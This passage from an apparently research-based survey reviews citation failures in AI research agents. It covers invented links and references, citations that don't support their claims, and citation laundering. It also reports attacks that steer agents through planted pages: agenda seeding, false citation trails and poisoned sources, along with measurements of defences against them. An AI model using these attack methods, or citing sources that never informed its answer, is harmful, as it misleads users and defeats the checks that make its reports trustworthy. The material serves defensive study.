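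Distinguishing invented links from dead ones helps a developer find the cause of a failure. A dead link suggests that the system found the page but relied on an old search index. Four OpenAI search models had no dead links, which suggests that they wrote plausible addresses without copying them from search results. Each of the four had only about 18 to 35 failed links, though, so the pattern could change in a larger sample.

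The archive test can be wrong in both directions. The Wayback Machine doesn't hold every page, so the test counts a real page as invented if the page disappeared before the archive copied it. Some websites also return an ordinary page for any address, which makes an invented link appear to work. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive push those rates up.

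Failure rates also vary by subject. In a larger set of 168,021 links from three models, 5.4% failed for business questions and 11.4% for theology questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. These links came from the source data that each provider's search tool returned, which may include pages the answers never cited.

### Correcting links before the reader sees them

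The same researchers released urlhealth, an 83-line program that labels a link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. They gave three models access to it on 435 questions and let the models replace bad links over several rounds.

| Model | Failed links before | Failed links after | Average rounds | Links labelled unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.5 | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 1.6 | 10.3% |
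| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.1 | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the results in the second column may look slightly better than they should. In a separate breakdown of all the links GPT-5.1 proposed, 2.4% were classified as dead or probably invented. The unknown links are mostly on sites that block automated requests, such as academic publishers. When the researchers opened 600 unknown links from the original answers in a real browser, 11% were dead and the rest were live or behind a paywall or other block. If the corrected answers had the same mix, about 2% of the links from GPT-5.1 and Claude would be dead but undetected by the tool.

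The model also has to act on the results. GPT-5 nano called the tool for up to 14 rounds but kept proposing links already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still didn't work.

An agent can catch invented links without contacting any website by comparing its citations with its log of retrieved pages. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) discarded invented links this way when they evaluated three research systems. Rao and colleagues suggest preventing invented links by letting a model cite only pages it has visited.

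### Invented references in published papers

A scholarly reference may have no link, so a checker has to look up its title, authors and journal. Models without search invent such references far more often than search systems invent links. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and searched for them in three databases. The share with no match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates somewhat overstate how often the models invented references, because a later web search found that 8 of 75 supposedly invented references were real.

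Naser also found that when at least three models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time. An agent could use this agreement to filter references, but would probably lose recent and obscure papers. The real references in the study were mostly famous, with median citation counts between 359 and 1,133, depending on the model.

Some invented references survive review and publication. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. A reference whose title isn't found in a database may still be real, since databases have gaps and software misreads titles. The researchers therefore set a baseline, the share of unmatched references before language models were widely used, and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in biology preprints on bioRxiv, 0.27% in biomedical journal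 articles, 0.39% in preprints on arXiv and 1.91% in social-science and law papers on SSRN.

These four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, if the trend continued to the end of the year. Most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones. Moderators at arXiv let through an estimated 79% of the invented references, and in a sample of biology preprints, 85% of the invented references remained after journal publication.

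A separate audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 fabricated citations in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). That is far fewer than Zhao and colleagues estimate for the same database, PubMed Central, where they put the number at about 8,100 for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* audit checked only references with an identifier, such as a DOI (the permanent code that publishers assign to a paper), so it missed invented references without one. Both studies show an increase. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with a fabricated citation rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

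This affects research agents too, because an agent can copy an invented reference from a genuine paper.

### How often reference checkers raise false alarms

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (*HALLMARK*, 2026) tested reference checkers on real computer-science references and on false ones, most of which they made by altering real entries. The table applies their results to a list of 1,000 references, 20 of them false, a share they consider realistic for conference submissions.

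| Checker | False references caught, of 20 | Real references flagged, of 980 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 4 | 42 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 with searches | 20 | 36 | 35% |

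Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more false references but also led it to flag more real ones. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or its details conflict with a record, and having a person check the other doubtful cases.

In the combination in the last row, a program called bibtex-updater settles the clear cases by fixed rules and passes only the uncertain ones to the model. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper limit. On a second set of references, the combination's false-positive rate rose from 3.7% to 5.8%.

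Recent papers cause more false alarms because some were published after the model was trained. Without searches, GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% on the main set to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. Research agents often cite recent work, so a model's memory is a poor check on their references.

Badalova and Mayr found similar problems in five available tools, which they tested on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33 of them.

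| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Good references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Some errors occurred because a tool misread a reference in a PDF before looking it up. The test is small, but even the tool with the fewest false alarms flagged more than a quarter of the good references.

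These tests also count some citations of real papers as problems because a detail is wrong, such as the conference. Kim and colleagues found that which checker performs best depends on whether flagging such a citation counts as a false accusation. It makes sense for a research agent to report wrong details and nonexistent papers separately, because a reader can usually still find a paper when a detail is wrong, whereas a claim that rests on a nonexistent paper is unsupported.

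### Real sources that don't support the claim

A checker can use natural language inference (NLI) to test whether a cited source supports a claim. It takes the source's text as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and passes the citation only if the premise entails the hypothesis. Suppose a report states that a filter jug removes 99% of lead and cites a page stating that it removes 99% of chlorine. The link works and the page is about the same jug, but the citation fails because the page neither entails nor contradicts the claim about lead.

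In a similar test, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations for *Cited but Not Verified*. They then fetched each cited page and had a language model judge it against the claim. The table shows five of the 14 models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the right subject | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
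| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A check of links alone would pass nearly all of these citations, including the half or so that don't support their claims.

Support also fell as the agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the supported share dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mixed up facts from the many pages they had read. More searching can dilute the influence of a planted page, as earlier experiments found, but it may also make the final report's citations less accurate.

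The percentages depend on how strict the test is. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. They also judged each source separately, so a claim that combines facts from two pages could fail on both. Rao and colleagues cite a benchmark with much higher figures, from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search.

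### Where support errors enter the pipeline

A research system usually passes information through several agents before it reaches the report. Hirsch and colleagues compared what each agent wrote with what that agent had received, which shows where an error began. For each sentence that needed a citation, their method works as follows:

1. Find every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If these passages don't fully support it, the agent has made something up.
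2. Remove the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer entail the sentence, the agent has relied on uncited material.
3. Look for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the agent has left them out.
4. Keep only the passages whose citations the sentence carries. If these no longer entail it, some citations are missing.

A language model carries out each step. Its verdicts matched human labels on 38 of 50 sentences (76%), so small differences in the results may not be meaningful.

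The researchers tested three open-source systems: MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q. In AI-Q, searcher agents collect material, researcher agents turn it into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report.

| Output in AI-Q | Share with a mistake |
|---|---|
| Extracts from single pages | 3.8% |
| Search summaries covering several pages | 62.0% |
| Researchers' notes | 70.8% |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% |

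MS-Agent's summaries of single pages were also reliable, with mistakes in only 0.9% of sentences. Errors became common when an agent combined several pages.

Even so, the method traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, such as a missing reference for a claim that its input supported. The method is somewhat biased toward this result because it works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent it finds that made a mistake. If a researcher's note was wrong and the orchestrator then added another error, the method attributes the failure only to the orchestrator.

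The systems also failed in different ways. TrajectoryKit, which runs on the small model gpt-oss-20b, often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Made-up content accounted for 95% of the errors in its reports. Its cited sources supported only 7.1% of the claims that needed a citation, compared with 58.7% for AI-Q.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes. The other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of supported claims from about 65% to 70%, but the standard errors were three to four points, so the gain is uncertain. Report quality showed no clear change. The share of citations that supported their claims rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction.

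The first change conflicts with Cordon-MAS, which keeps retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer. Giving that model the original extracts makes its citations more accurate but also exposes it to any confident wording in them.

### When the cited source did not drive the answer

A citation can pass a support check even if the model never used the source. A model might state from its training that a filter jug removes chlorine, then cite a page that happens to agree. Rao and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 57% of citations in RAG answers arise this way.

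van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to add a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. The model can therefore choose an answer and a citation by partly separate processes, although the experiment covered only one small model and very short documents.

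An attacker can exploit that separation to produce citation laundering, in which a false answer carries a citation to a trusted source that doesn't support it. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) tested this on 100 questions with three sources each. Two sources contained the evidence for the right answer, and the attacker controlled the third, which stated a false answer in ordinary prose with no instructions to the model. The model's choice of which source to cite depended partly on the order and labels of the sources. Without an attack, Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited the second source in 25% of answers and the first in 6%. Laundering was usually several times as common when the trusted source came second.

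Misleading the model was much easier than controlling which source it cited. The strongest attack without instructions raised the share of false answers from 1% to 68%, but only 13% of answers were both false and credited to the trusted source.

Guo calls that 13% the nominal laundering rate. The causal rate, which counts only the laundered answers that the planted source influenced more than any other source did, was 5%. Of the 13 laundered answers, the planted source had the most influence in five, the cited source in seven and the remaining source in one. The paper's abstract says that the planted source drove the answer in every measured case, but that measurement left out the strongest attack.

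The nominal laundering rate varied from 0% to 64% across six small open models. Guo concludes that models that cite readily are more vulnerable. A model that almost never cites can rarely launder a citation, but otherwise the two rates are only loosely related. Qwen3-8B cited the trusted source in 60% of answers without an attack and had a laundering rate of 9%, while Gemma-4-E4B cited it in 36% and had a laundering rate of 64%.

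### Why support checking rejects too much

A laundered citation attributes a false answer to a trusted source that doesn't support it, so an accurate support check should reject the answer. Guo's checker rejected 11 of the 13 laundered answers from the strongest attack, but it also rejected 29 of 49 answers with citations (59%) when there was no attack. A system that withheld every rejected answer would lose more than half of its cited answers in ordinary use.

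Many of the false alarms came from sentences that only named a source, such as "this information comes from the second document". Such a sentence contains no claim for the checker to compare with the source. Skipping these sentences would reduce the false alarms, but an attacker could then hide a false attribution in one.

The 59% may overstate how often the checker was wrong. The model answered only 46% of the questions correctly without an attack, so some of the 29 rejected answers may have lacked support. The questions also required facts from more than one source, so a single cited source could easily have contained only part of the evidence.

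A more basic limit, according to Guo, is that the checker reads only the cited source. It can detect that the source doesn't support the claim, but not whether another page caused the error, or which one. This matters for repairing an answer or investigating an attack. It matters less to a developer who only wants to withhold unsupported claims, since the main problem there is the false alarms.

### Removing each source in turn

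Guo's defence tests which source influenced the answer by removing each one and running the model again. Let p be the probabilities the model gives to possible answers when it has all the sources, and qᵢ the probabilities without source i. For a one-word answer, the influence of source i is

Δᵢ = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / qᵢ(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if removing the source changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. For a longer answer, the test adds up the values for each word and ignores the citation markers.

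Suppose a user asks whether a filter jug removes lead, and a model that has three pages about the jug answers "yes". The model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and cites the laboratory.

| Page removed | Probability of "yes" without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 20% | 1.15 |
| Laboratory | 95% | 0.02 |
| Shop | 85% | 0.01 |

The test then computes the gap between the most influential source and the cited one:

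gap = largest Δ − Δ of the cited source.

Here the gap is 1.15 − 0.02 = 1.13, because the answer came mainly from the manufacturer but cites the laboratory. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the system removes the most influential source and writes a new answer. With three sources, the test takes four passes through the model, one with all the sources and three with a different source left out each time.

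Guo set the threshold so that 95% of clean answers would fall at or below it. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B the threshold was zero, so the test flagged every answer whose cited source was not the most influential one.

| Attack | Laundered answers flagged | False alarms, as a share of answers with citations | Laundering rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence false claim | 2 of 6 | 11.4% | 6%, 4% |
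| Planted instruction | 10 of 13 | 6.4% | 13%, 3% |
| Realistic page without instructions | 6 of 13 | 15.2% | 13%, 7% |

Clean accuracy stayed at 46%. In about 40% of flagged cases, the new answer was correct.

The test flagged fewer than half of the laundered answers from the realistic page. A different threshold would not have helped, because in the seven answers it missed, the cited source was also the most influential one, so the gap was zero. Those answers were still false, and an accurate support check could have caught them. Running both checks might therefore catch more than either alone, though with more false alarms, but Guo doesn't report a combined test.

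The test works only if a model normally cites the source it relied on, so it failed on Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, which cite heavily. Even without an attack, these models often credited sources that had little influence on their answers, which made the gap large. Thresholds based on those clean answers were so high that the test caught nothing, while a threshold of zero produced false-positive rates of 28% to 45%.

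An adaptive attacker made the answer depend more on the trusted source, which raised the nominal laundering rate from 13% to 21%. After the defence, 12% of answers were still laundered, up from 7% with the original attack. The causal rate stayed at 5%, so the adaptive attack produced more answers with misleading citations, but no more answers driven mainly by the planted page.

If two planted pages make the same false claim, removing one leaves the other in place, so the answer may hardly change and both pages can appear unimportant. Guo acknowledges that removing sources one at a time works less well when several jointly determine an answer. The test also needs the model's word probabilities, so a developer can't run it on a commercial model that doesn't provide them.

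### Keeping an audit trail for each claim

These checks are meant to reconstruct the link between a claim and its evidence after the agent has written the report. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording that link during the research. Its audit trail is a graph that connects each claim to the reasoning steps and source passages behind it, with labels such as "supports" and "contradicts". An ordinary activity log would show that the agent opened a laboratory's page, but not which sentence in the report is based on it.

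They propose four measures of how easily someone can check a report:

- **Coverage** is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to a source.
- **Soundness** is the share of citations whose source entails the claim, according to an NLI model.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions.
- **Audit effort** is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

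Suppose a report makes 40 claims and a reader can trace 30 of them, so its coverage is 75%. If 35 of its 50 citations pass the NLI test, its soundness is 70%. If its sources conflict on eight points and the report mentions two of those conflicts, its contradiction transparency is 25%. Auditing all 40 claims at three minutes each would take two hours.

Contradiction transparency can reveal omissions that the other checks miss, such as when a report accurately cites one laboratory but leaves out another that found the opposite. But someone has to find all the conflicts before calculating it. Errors by the NLI model also affect the soundness score. The recorded reasoning steps may not match how the model reached its answer, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards, just as it can add a plausible citation.

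Rasheed and colleagues propose an untested defence in which an agent checks its claims while it writes and holds back those that fail. They argue for checking during writing because a later audit can't recover reasoning that nobody recorded.

### Accurate citations to poisoned pages

An audit trail can only lead back to a source, and the source may be false. Suppose a manufacturer publishes an invented test report stating that its water filter jug removes 99% of lead. An agent reads the page, repeats the figure and cites it. The link works, and the Wayback Machine may have a copy. The citation passes a support check because the page states the claim. It also passes the deletion test because the agent did base its answer on the cited page.

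Guo reports that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, treats an agent's faithful citation of a poisoned source as a separate kind of citation manipulation. Existence and support checks compare a report with its sources, so they can't detect an error that appears in both.

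## What the defences cost in a working research agent

A defence that works on a single search may be less effective in an agent that plans its own research, and may require more computation because the agent repeats each check for many pages over several rounds. Luo and colleagues measured both effects in 3,520 runs of a research agent in an offline sandbox. They tested agenda seeding, an attack in which planted pages introduce an invented criterion for comparing products and leave the agent to draw the conclusion.

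### How an invented criterion changes the answer

The researchers took 20 kinds of consumer product, such as robot vacuums and portable power stations, and invented five models of each, with scores on four ordinary criteria. One model led on three of the four and was the correct recommendation. The attacker wanted the agent to recommend the model in third place. For each kind of product, a language model wrote 18 honest pages based on the scores. A sparse version kept only six of these pages to imitate subjects that few people write about.

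The agent searched in three rounds, writing new queries after each one, then wrote a short report naming a top pick. It ran on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Kimi-K3, with extended reasoning switched off.

Every attack used three pages on three new websites, and the attacker didn't know the agent's queries. In one attack, the pages promoted the attacker's product as the best. A second attack added an instruction addressed to AI assistants. In agenda seeding, one page was a buying guide that never mentioned the attacker's product. It agreed with the honest reviews but also introduced a made-up measurement, and the other two pages reported that the product did very well on it.

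| Attack | Attacker's pick: 18 honest pages, 6 honest pages | Correct pick: 18 honest pages, 6 honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Promotion | 0%, 6% | 98%, 93% |
| Promotion with an instruction | 5%, 1% | 94%, 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16%, 28% | 80%, 64% |

The agent read the promotional pages in every run and nearly always cited them, but most of the other pages contradicted them. None of the honest pages mentioned the invented measurement, so none contradicted it, and about 97% of the reports under agenda seeding included it. The models weighted it differently. DeepSeek included it in every report but chose the attacker's product in only 5% of runs, compared with 30% for Kimi and 35% for Qwen.

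In 80% of the runs, the agent then searched for the measurement by name, but the attack didn't depend entirely on those searches, since general queries often returned the attacker's pages in the first round. When the researchers allowed only one round, Qwen and DeepSeek still chose the attacker's product in 6.2% of runs, down from 12.5%.

### Four defences in the same agent

The researchers then tested four defences with Qwen and DeepSeek, using 160 runs for each figure in the table.

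| Defence | Attacker's pick | Correct pick under attack | Clean accuracy | Tokens per clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 10,400 |
| Injection detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 17,600 |
| Query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 10,300 |
| Verification prompting | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% | 10,700 |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% | 10,500 |

To detect injections, a model checked each new page for text that tried to command an AI. It caught every page with a planted instruction and flagged no honest pages. It also flagged none of the agenda-seeding pages, which contained no instructions, so the agent reached the same conclusions as it did without the check, while using about 69% more tokens.

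Query anchoring discards a follow-up query if its embedding is too far from that of the user's question. The researchers set the threshold to keep 90% of follow-up queries in clean runs. It discarded only 39% of the queries that named the invented measurement, because a query about a power station's stability is still close in topic to a question about power stations. Fewer runs searched for the measurement (54% instead of 76%), but the attacker's pages also came up in general searches, and the share of attacker's picks didn't change. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier test of the same idea on ten questions, in which the share of contaminated research fell from 38.5% to 18.3%. That test measured the spread of contamination, which can fall without changing the final answer.

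Verification prompting added instructions to cross-check sources, distrust criteria found only in a few sources or only in promotional ones, and draw conclusions only from claims that several independent sources supported. It was the only defence that greatly reduced how often the agent chose the attacker's pick, largely because it made the agent less willing to answer. With the prompt, 12.5% of clean reports and 22.5% of attacked ones named no top pick. The agent also made fewer correct picks under attack, which fits Bi and colleagues' finding that checking seldom leads an agent to correct itself.

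Most of the loss in clean accuracy came from DeepSeek, whose accuracy dropped to 76.2%, so Qwen's must have been about 96%. Without any defence, DeepSeek had chosen the attacker's product in only 5% of attacked runs. Its clean accuracy therefore fell by almost 24 points, while its attack success rate could fall by at most 5.

Luo and colleagues devised provenance tagging, a form of relation gating that follows the agent's searches. If a query depends on a named concept that only one website has mentioned so far, the system labels the pages first found through that query as having a single origin. The agent may read these pages but must not let them decide the answer, because pages found by searching for a term will all mention it and so aren't independent evidence that the term matters.

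The tags prevented 8 of the 32 attacker's picks and caused no new ones. They appeared in only 21% of attacked runs, because the attacker's pages often arrived through a general search. An adaptive attacker did better by mentioning the measurement on two websites from the start, still using three pages in all. This attack succeeded in 18.8% of runs without a defence, 17.5% with tagging (two fewer runs) and 6.9% with verification prompting.

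Provenance tagging did not measurably reduce clean accuracy, but the test was unlikely to reveal a reduction because the only new criterion in the sandbox was false. In real research, a new criterion may be sound. For example, a single laboratory might be the first to report that filter jugs stop removing lead long before the cartridge's replacement date. If an agent searched for more on this, provenance tagging would prevent it from using the pages it found to decide the answer.

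These rates come from a small set of generated pages, a simple word-based search engine and a simple agent. They are better evidence of how each defence fails than of how often a commercial product would fail.

### When verification prompting is worth its cost

Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Let p be the share of questions under attack, and let c be the harm from recommending the attacker's product, relative to the value of a correct recommendation. Suppose any other outcome, including no recommendation, has no value, and that the agent never chooses the attacker's product in clean runs.

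For every 100 attacked questions, the warning prevents 11.2 attacker's picks but loses 6.9 correct ones. For every 100 clean questions, it loses 13.8 correct picks. It therefore breaks even when

p(11.2c − 6.9) = 13.8(1 − p),

which gives

p = 13.8 / (11.2c + 6.9).

Counting a refusal as worthless may be too harsh, since a user who gets no recommendation can look elsewhere. The last column of the table shows the results if a refusal is worth half as much as a correct answer, assuming that the agent always makes a pick when it isn't given the warning.

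| Cost of an attacker's pick (c) | Share attacked at break-even, refusal worth nothing | Share attacked at break-even, refusal worth half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 12% | 6% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The warning would rarely be worthwhile if the worst outcome is buying a mediocre vacuum cleaner. If one question in a thousand is under attack and a refusal is worth nothing, the warning is worthwhile only when an attacker's pick does at least about 1,230 times as much harm as a correct pick does good. A developer could add the warning only to questions where errors do serious harm, or where a search returns few pages, which is when agenda seeding works best.

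The calculation is sensitive to small samples. The 6.9 correct picks lost under attack come from a difference of 11 runs, and without that loss the break-even share for c = 1 would be 55% instead of 76%. The result also depends on the model. For DeepSeek, even if the warning had prevented every attacker's pick without losing any correct ones under attack, the break-even share at c = 10 would have been 32%.

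### A general warning and a specific one

Some warnings help more than others. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes 100 questions whose answers an agent must work out from scattered business records. In one, the agent must find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right supplier, but no document names it as the answer. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that directly stated a wrong answer.

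That document reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4, and from more than 80% to 1.0% for both DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5. Three pages with a direct false claim had almost no effect in Luo and colleagues' sandbox, where the honest pages compared the products openly. Here, only the false document contained a ready-made answer.

GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every run. But with the false document present, it made 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1 and collected a complete set of records for 16 questions instead of 45. The researchers tried several ways to help it. The last column counts only questions the model got right without the false document.

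| Help given to GPT-5.4 | Correct with the false document, of 100 | Right answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify evidence | 28 | 69.1% |
| Instruction to check summaries against records, first version | 67 | 19.8% |
| Same, second version | 64 | 21.0% |
| A true report that states the answer | 63 | 35.8% |
| All the records placed in the prompt, no searching | 91 | 8.0% |

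The two specific instructions did far better than the general one, but the researchers wrote them knowing that the false document would be a summary. They therefore treat them as probes of what the model can do, not as fair tests of a defence. The second row is closer to the situation of a developer who doesn't know what form the false page will take. The scores also come only from runs with the false document, so they don't show how many correct answers the agent would lose by following the instructions in ordinary use.

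The last row suggests that GPT-5.4 could usually reconcile the evidence once it had all of it. The researchers offer a simple model of why it often doesn't get that far. Suppose an agent has seen the false answer and needs m more steps to find a refutation, and that it stops at each step with probability s. If it always continues successfully when it doesn't stop, it accepts the false answer with probability

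1 − (1 − s)^m.

If an agent has a 20% chance of stopping at each of four steps, it has a 59% chance of stopping at one of them. Raising the limit on searches wouldn't help, because the agent stops before it reaches the limit. A developer would have to make it keep checking, and pay for the extra searches even when the sources are clean.

### False pages and false trails

An attacker can also waste an agent's effort without making it believe anything false. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes POTEMKIN, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. One kind of test mixes false passages into the search results. The other adds fake academic papers that cite each other in a circle, so an agent that follows the references uses up its limited steps.

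The table shows five models from the later part of the study. In the first test, half of the passages were false. The second column excludes questions the agent declined to answer.

| Model | Wrong verdicts with false passages | Runs that entered a false trail | Steps wasted on fake papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
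| Kimi-K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |

The results of Zhan and colleagues don't show a trade-off between models in resisting the two kinds of attack, though they conclude that resistance to one often goes with greater weakness to the other. The two models that best resisted false passages also entered the fewest false trails. Among the older models in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fewest wrong verdicts and Qwen2.5-72B the most. Of the four older models that used their tools properly, Claude was also the least likely to enter a trail and Qwen the most likely. A fifth, Llama-3-70B, entered a trail in only 5.6% of runs, but it followed references in so few runs that this is little evidence of resistance. It entered a trail in seven of the eight runs where it used the tools enough to be tested.

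The results suggest that success against false passages doesn't guarantee success against false trails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected most of the false passages but still entered more than half of the trails. The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict which attacks of one kind would succeed, then applied it to the other kind. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, where 0.5 is chance. The average rate of wrong verdicts fell from 58% in the older models to 43% in the newer ones, but the rate of entering false trails, excluding Llama, stayed at about 73%. A developer who tests a defence only against false passages could therefore miss its weakness against false trails.

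Zhan and colleagues also ran an exploratory test of two low-overhead defences, a perplexity filter and a prompt instructing the agent to scrutinize what its tools returned.

| Defence | False passages succeeded | False trails succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 48.5% | 83% |
| Perplexity filter | 22% | 0% | 48% |
| Prompt to scrutinize | 14% | 0% | 54% |
| Both | 16% | 0% | 58% |

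The zeros are less impressive because the filter had a false-positive rate of 100% at its original threshold. A looser threshold lowered this only to 70%. The paper gives the task completion rate at the looser threshold as 58% in one place and 90% in another, so the filter's exact effect on task completion is unclear.

The loss from a prompt that urges caution therefore varies widely. It was 29 points here and about 14 in Luo and colleagues' sandbox, while Bi and colleagues' warning hardly changed how useful the answers were when there was no attack. The wording may be one reason. Bi and colleagues told their agents what to check, whereas Luo and colleagues also forbade conclusions without several independent sources, which a small collection of pages may not contain.

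### Defences compared side by side

No published experiment appears to have tested source filtering, relation gating and citation checking together in one agent against laundered, outdated, confidently worded and falsely cited sources. Luo and colleagues found that only 14 of 34 security studies of research agents tested any defence, and that 8 of those relied on prompts or surface-level detection.

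Most existing comparisons cover only one problem. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) tests eight defences against planted passages on the same questions and document collections. They include source filters such as TrustRAG and RAGDefender, and one relation gate, ReliabilityRAG. The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues also covers only poisoning. Neither design can show whether a filter that removes planted passages also discards the notice that replaces an outdated rule.

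Guo tried both a perplexity filter and citation checks on laundered citations. The filter couldn't distinguish realistic planted pages from ordinary text, so any protection had to come from the citation checks, which raised false alarms. Combining defences doesn't always help. Zhu and colleagues tested a warning and a report check, and for one of three models the two worked slightly worse together than separately.

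A fair comparison would need harmless cases that closely resemble the attacks. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) describes one way to build them, for agents that share a store of claims. In some groups of articles, every article cites the same document, while in others the articles cite independent documents that make the same claim. The researchers matched the groups' surface features so that the right decision depends only on where the claim came from.

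*Triage-PiEvo* (2026) gives some idea of how much the distinction matters. It tests a scientific agent that revises its principles as evidence arrives, and measures how often the agent makes revisions it shouldn't.

| Version of the agent | False revisions |
|---|---|
| Full system | 4.8% |
| Ignores how reliable each channel of evidence has been | 19.2% |
| Accepts evidence after one confirmation | 22.4% |
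| Skips verification on data held back for the purpose | 34.5% |
| Counts a repeat from the same source as independent | 45.8% |

Counting repeated evidence as independent caused the most harm. The full system spent $0.24 on verification, compared with $0.14 for the version that needed only one confirmation, and it didn't miss more true findings (it found 92.4%, against 89.2%). This agent could run new checks on its evidence, but a research agent reading the web often can't repeat a laboratory's test and has to work out from the pages alone whether two reports are independent.

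### Costs that tests seldom measure

Few studies report how much delay a defence adds for the user. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) does, for a system that detects attacks on computer networks. A query took 1,912 milliseconds on average, of which the language model took 1,866 and the defence roughly 5 to 35. The defence added little delay, but at the poisoning levels used to compare its parts, versions with its main protective layer detected attacks slightly less well than the undefended system.

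Defences that make extra calls to the language model take longer. *RAGuard* (2026), a layered design that shares its name with the filter Kumar and Sahaym tested, adds one call per retrieved passage plus one more, so five passages require six extra calls. At the same rate, an agent that read 50 pages would need 51. Guo's test, which removes each source in turn, also needs more passes through the model as the number of sources grows. A faster version limited to the top two sources takes three or four passes. That saves little with only three sources but could save a great deal in a long report.

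Luo and colleagues report token counts, which measure what a defence costs better than how much delay it adds. An agent can check 20 pages in parallel and wait only for the slowest check, but a second agent that reviews the report can't start until the first has finished it.

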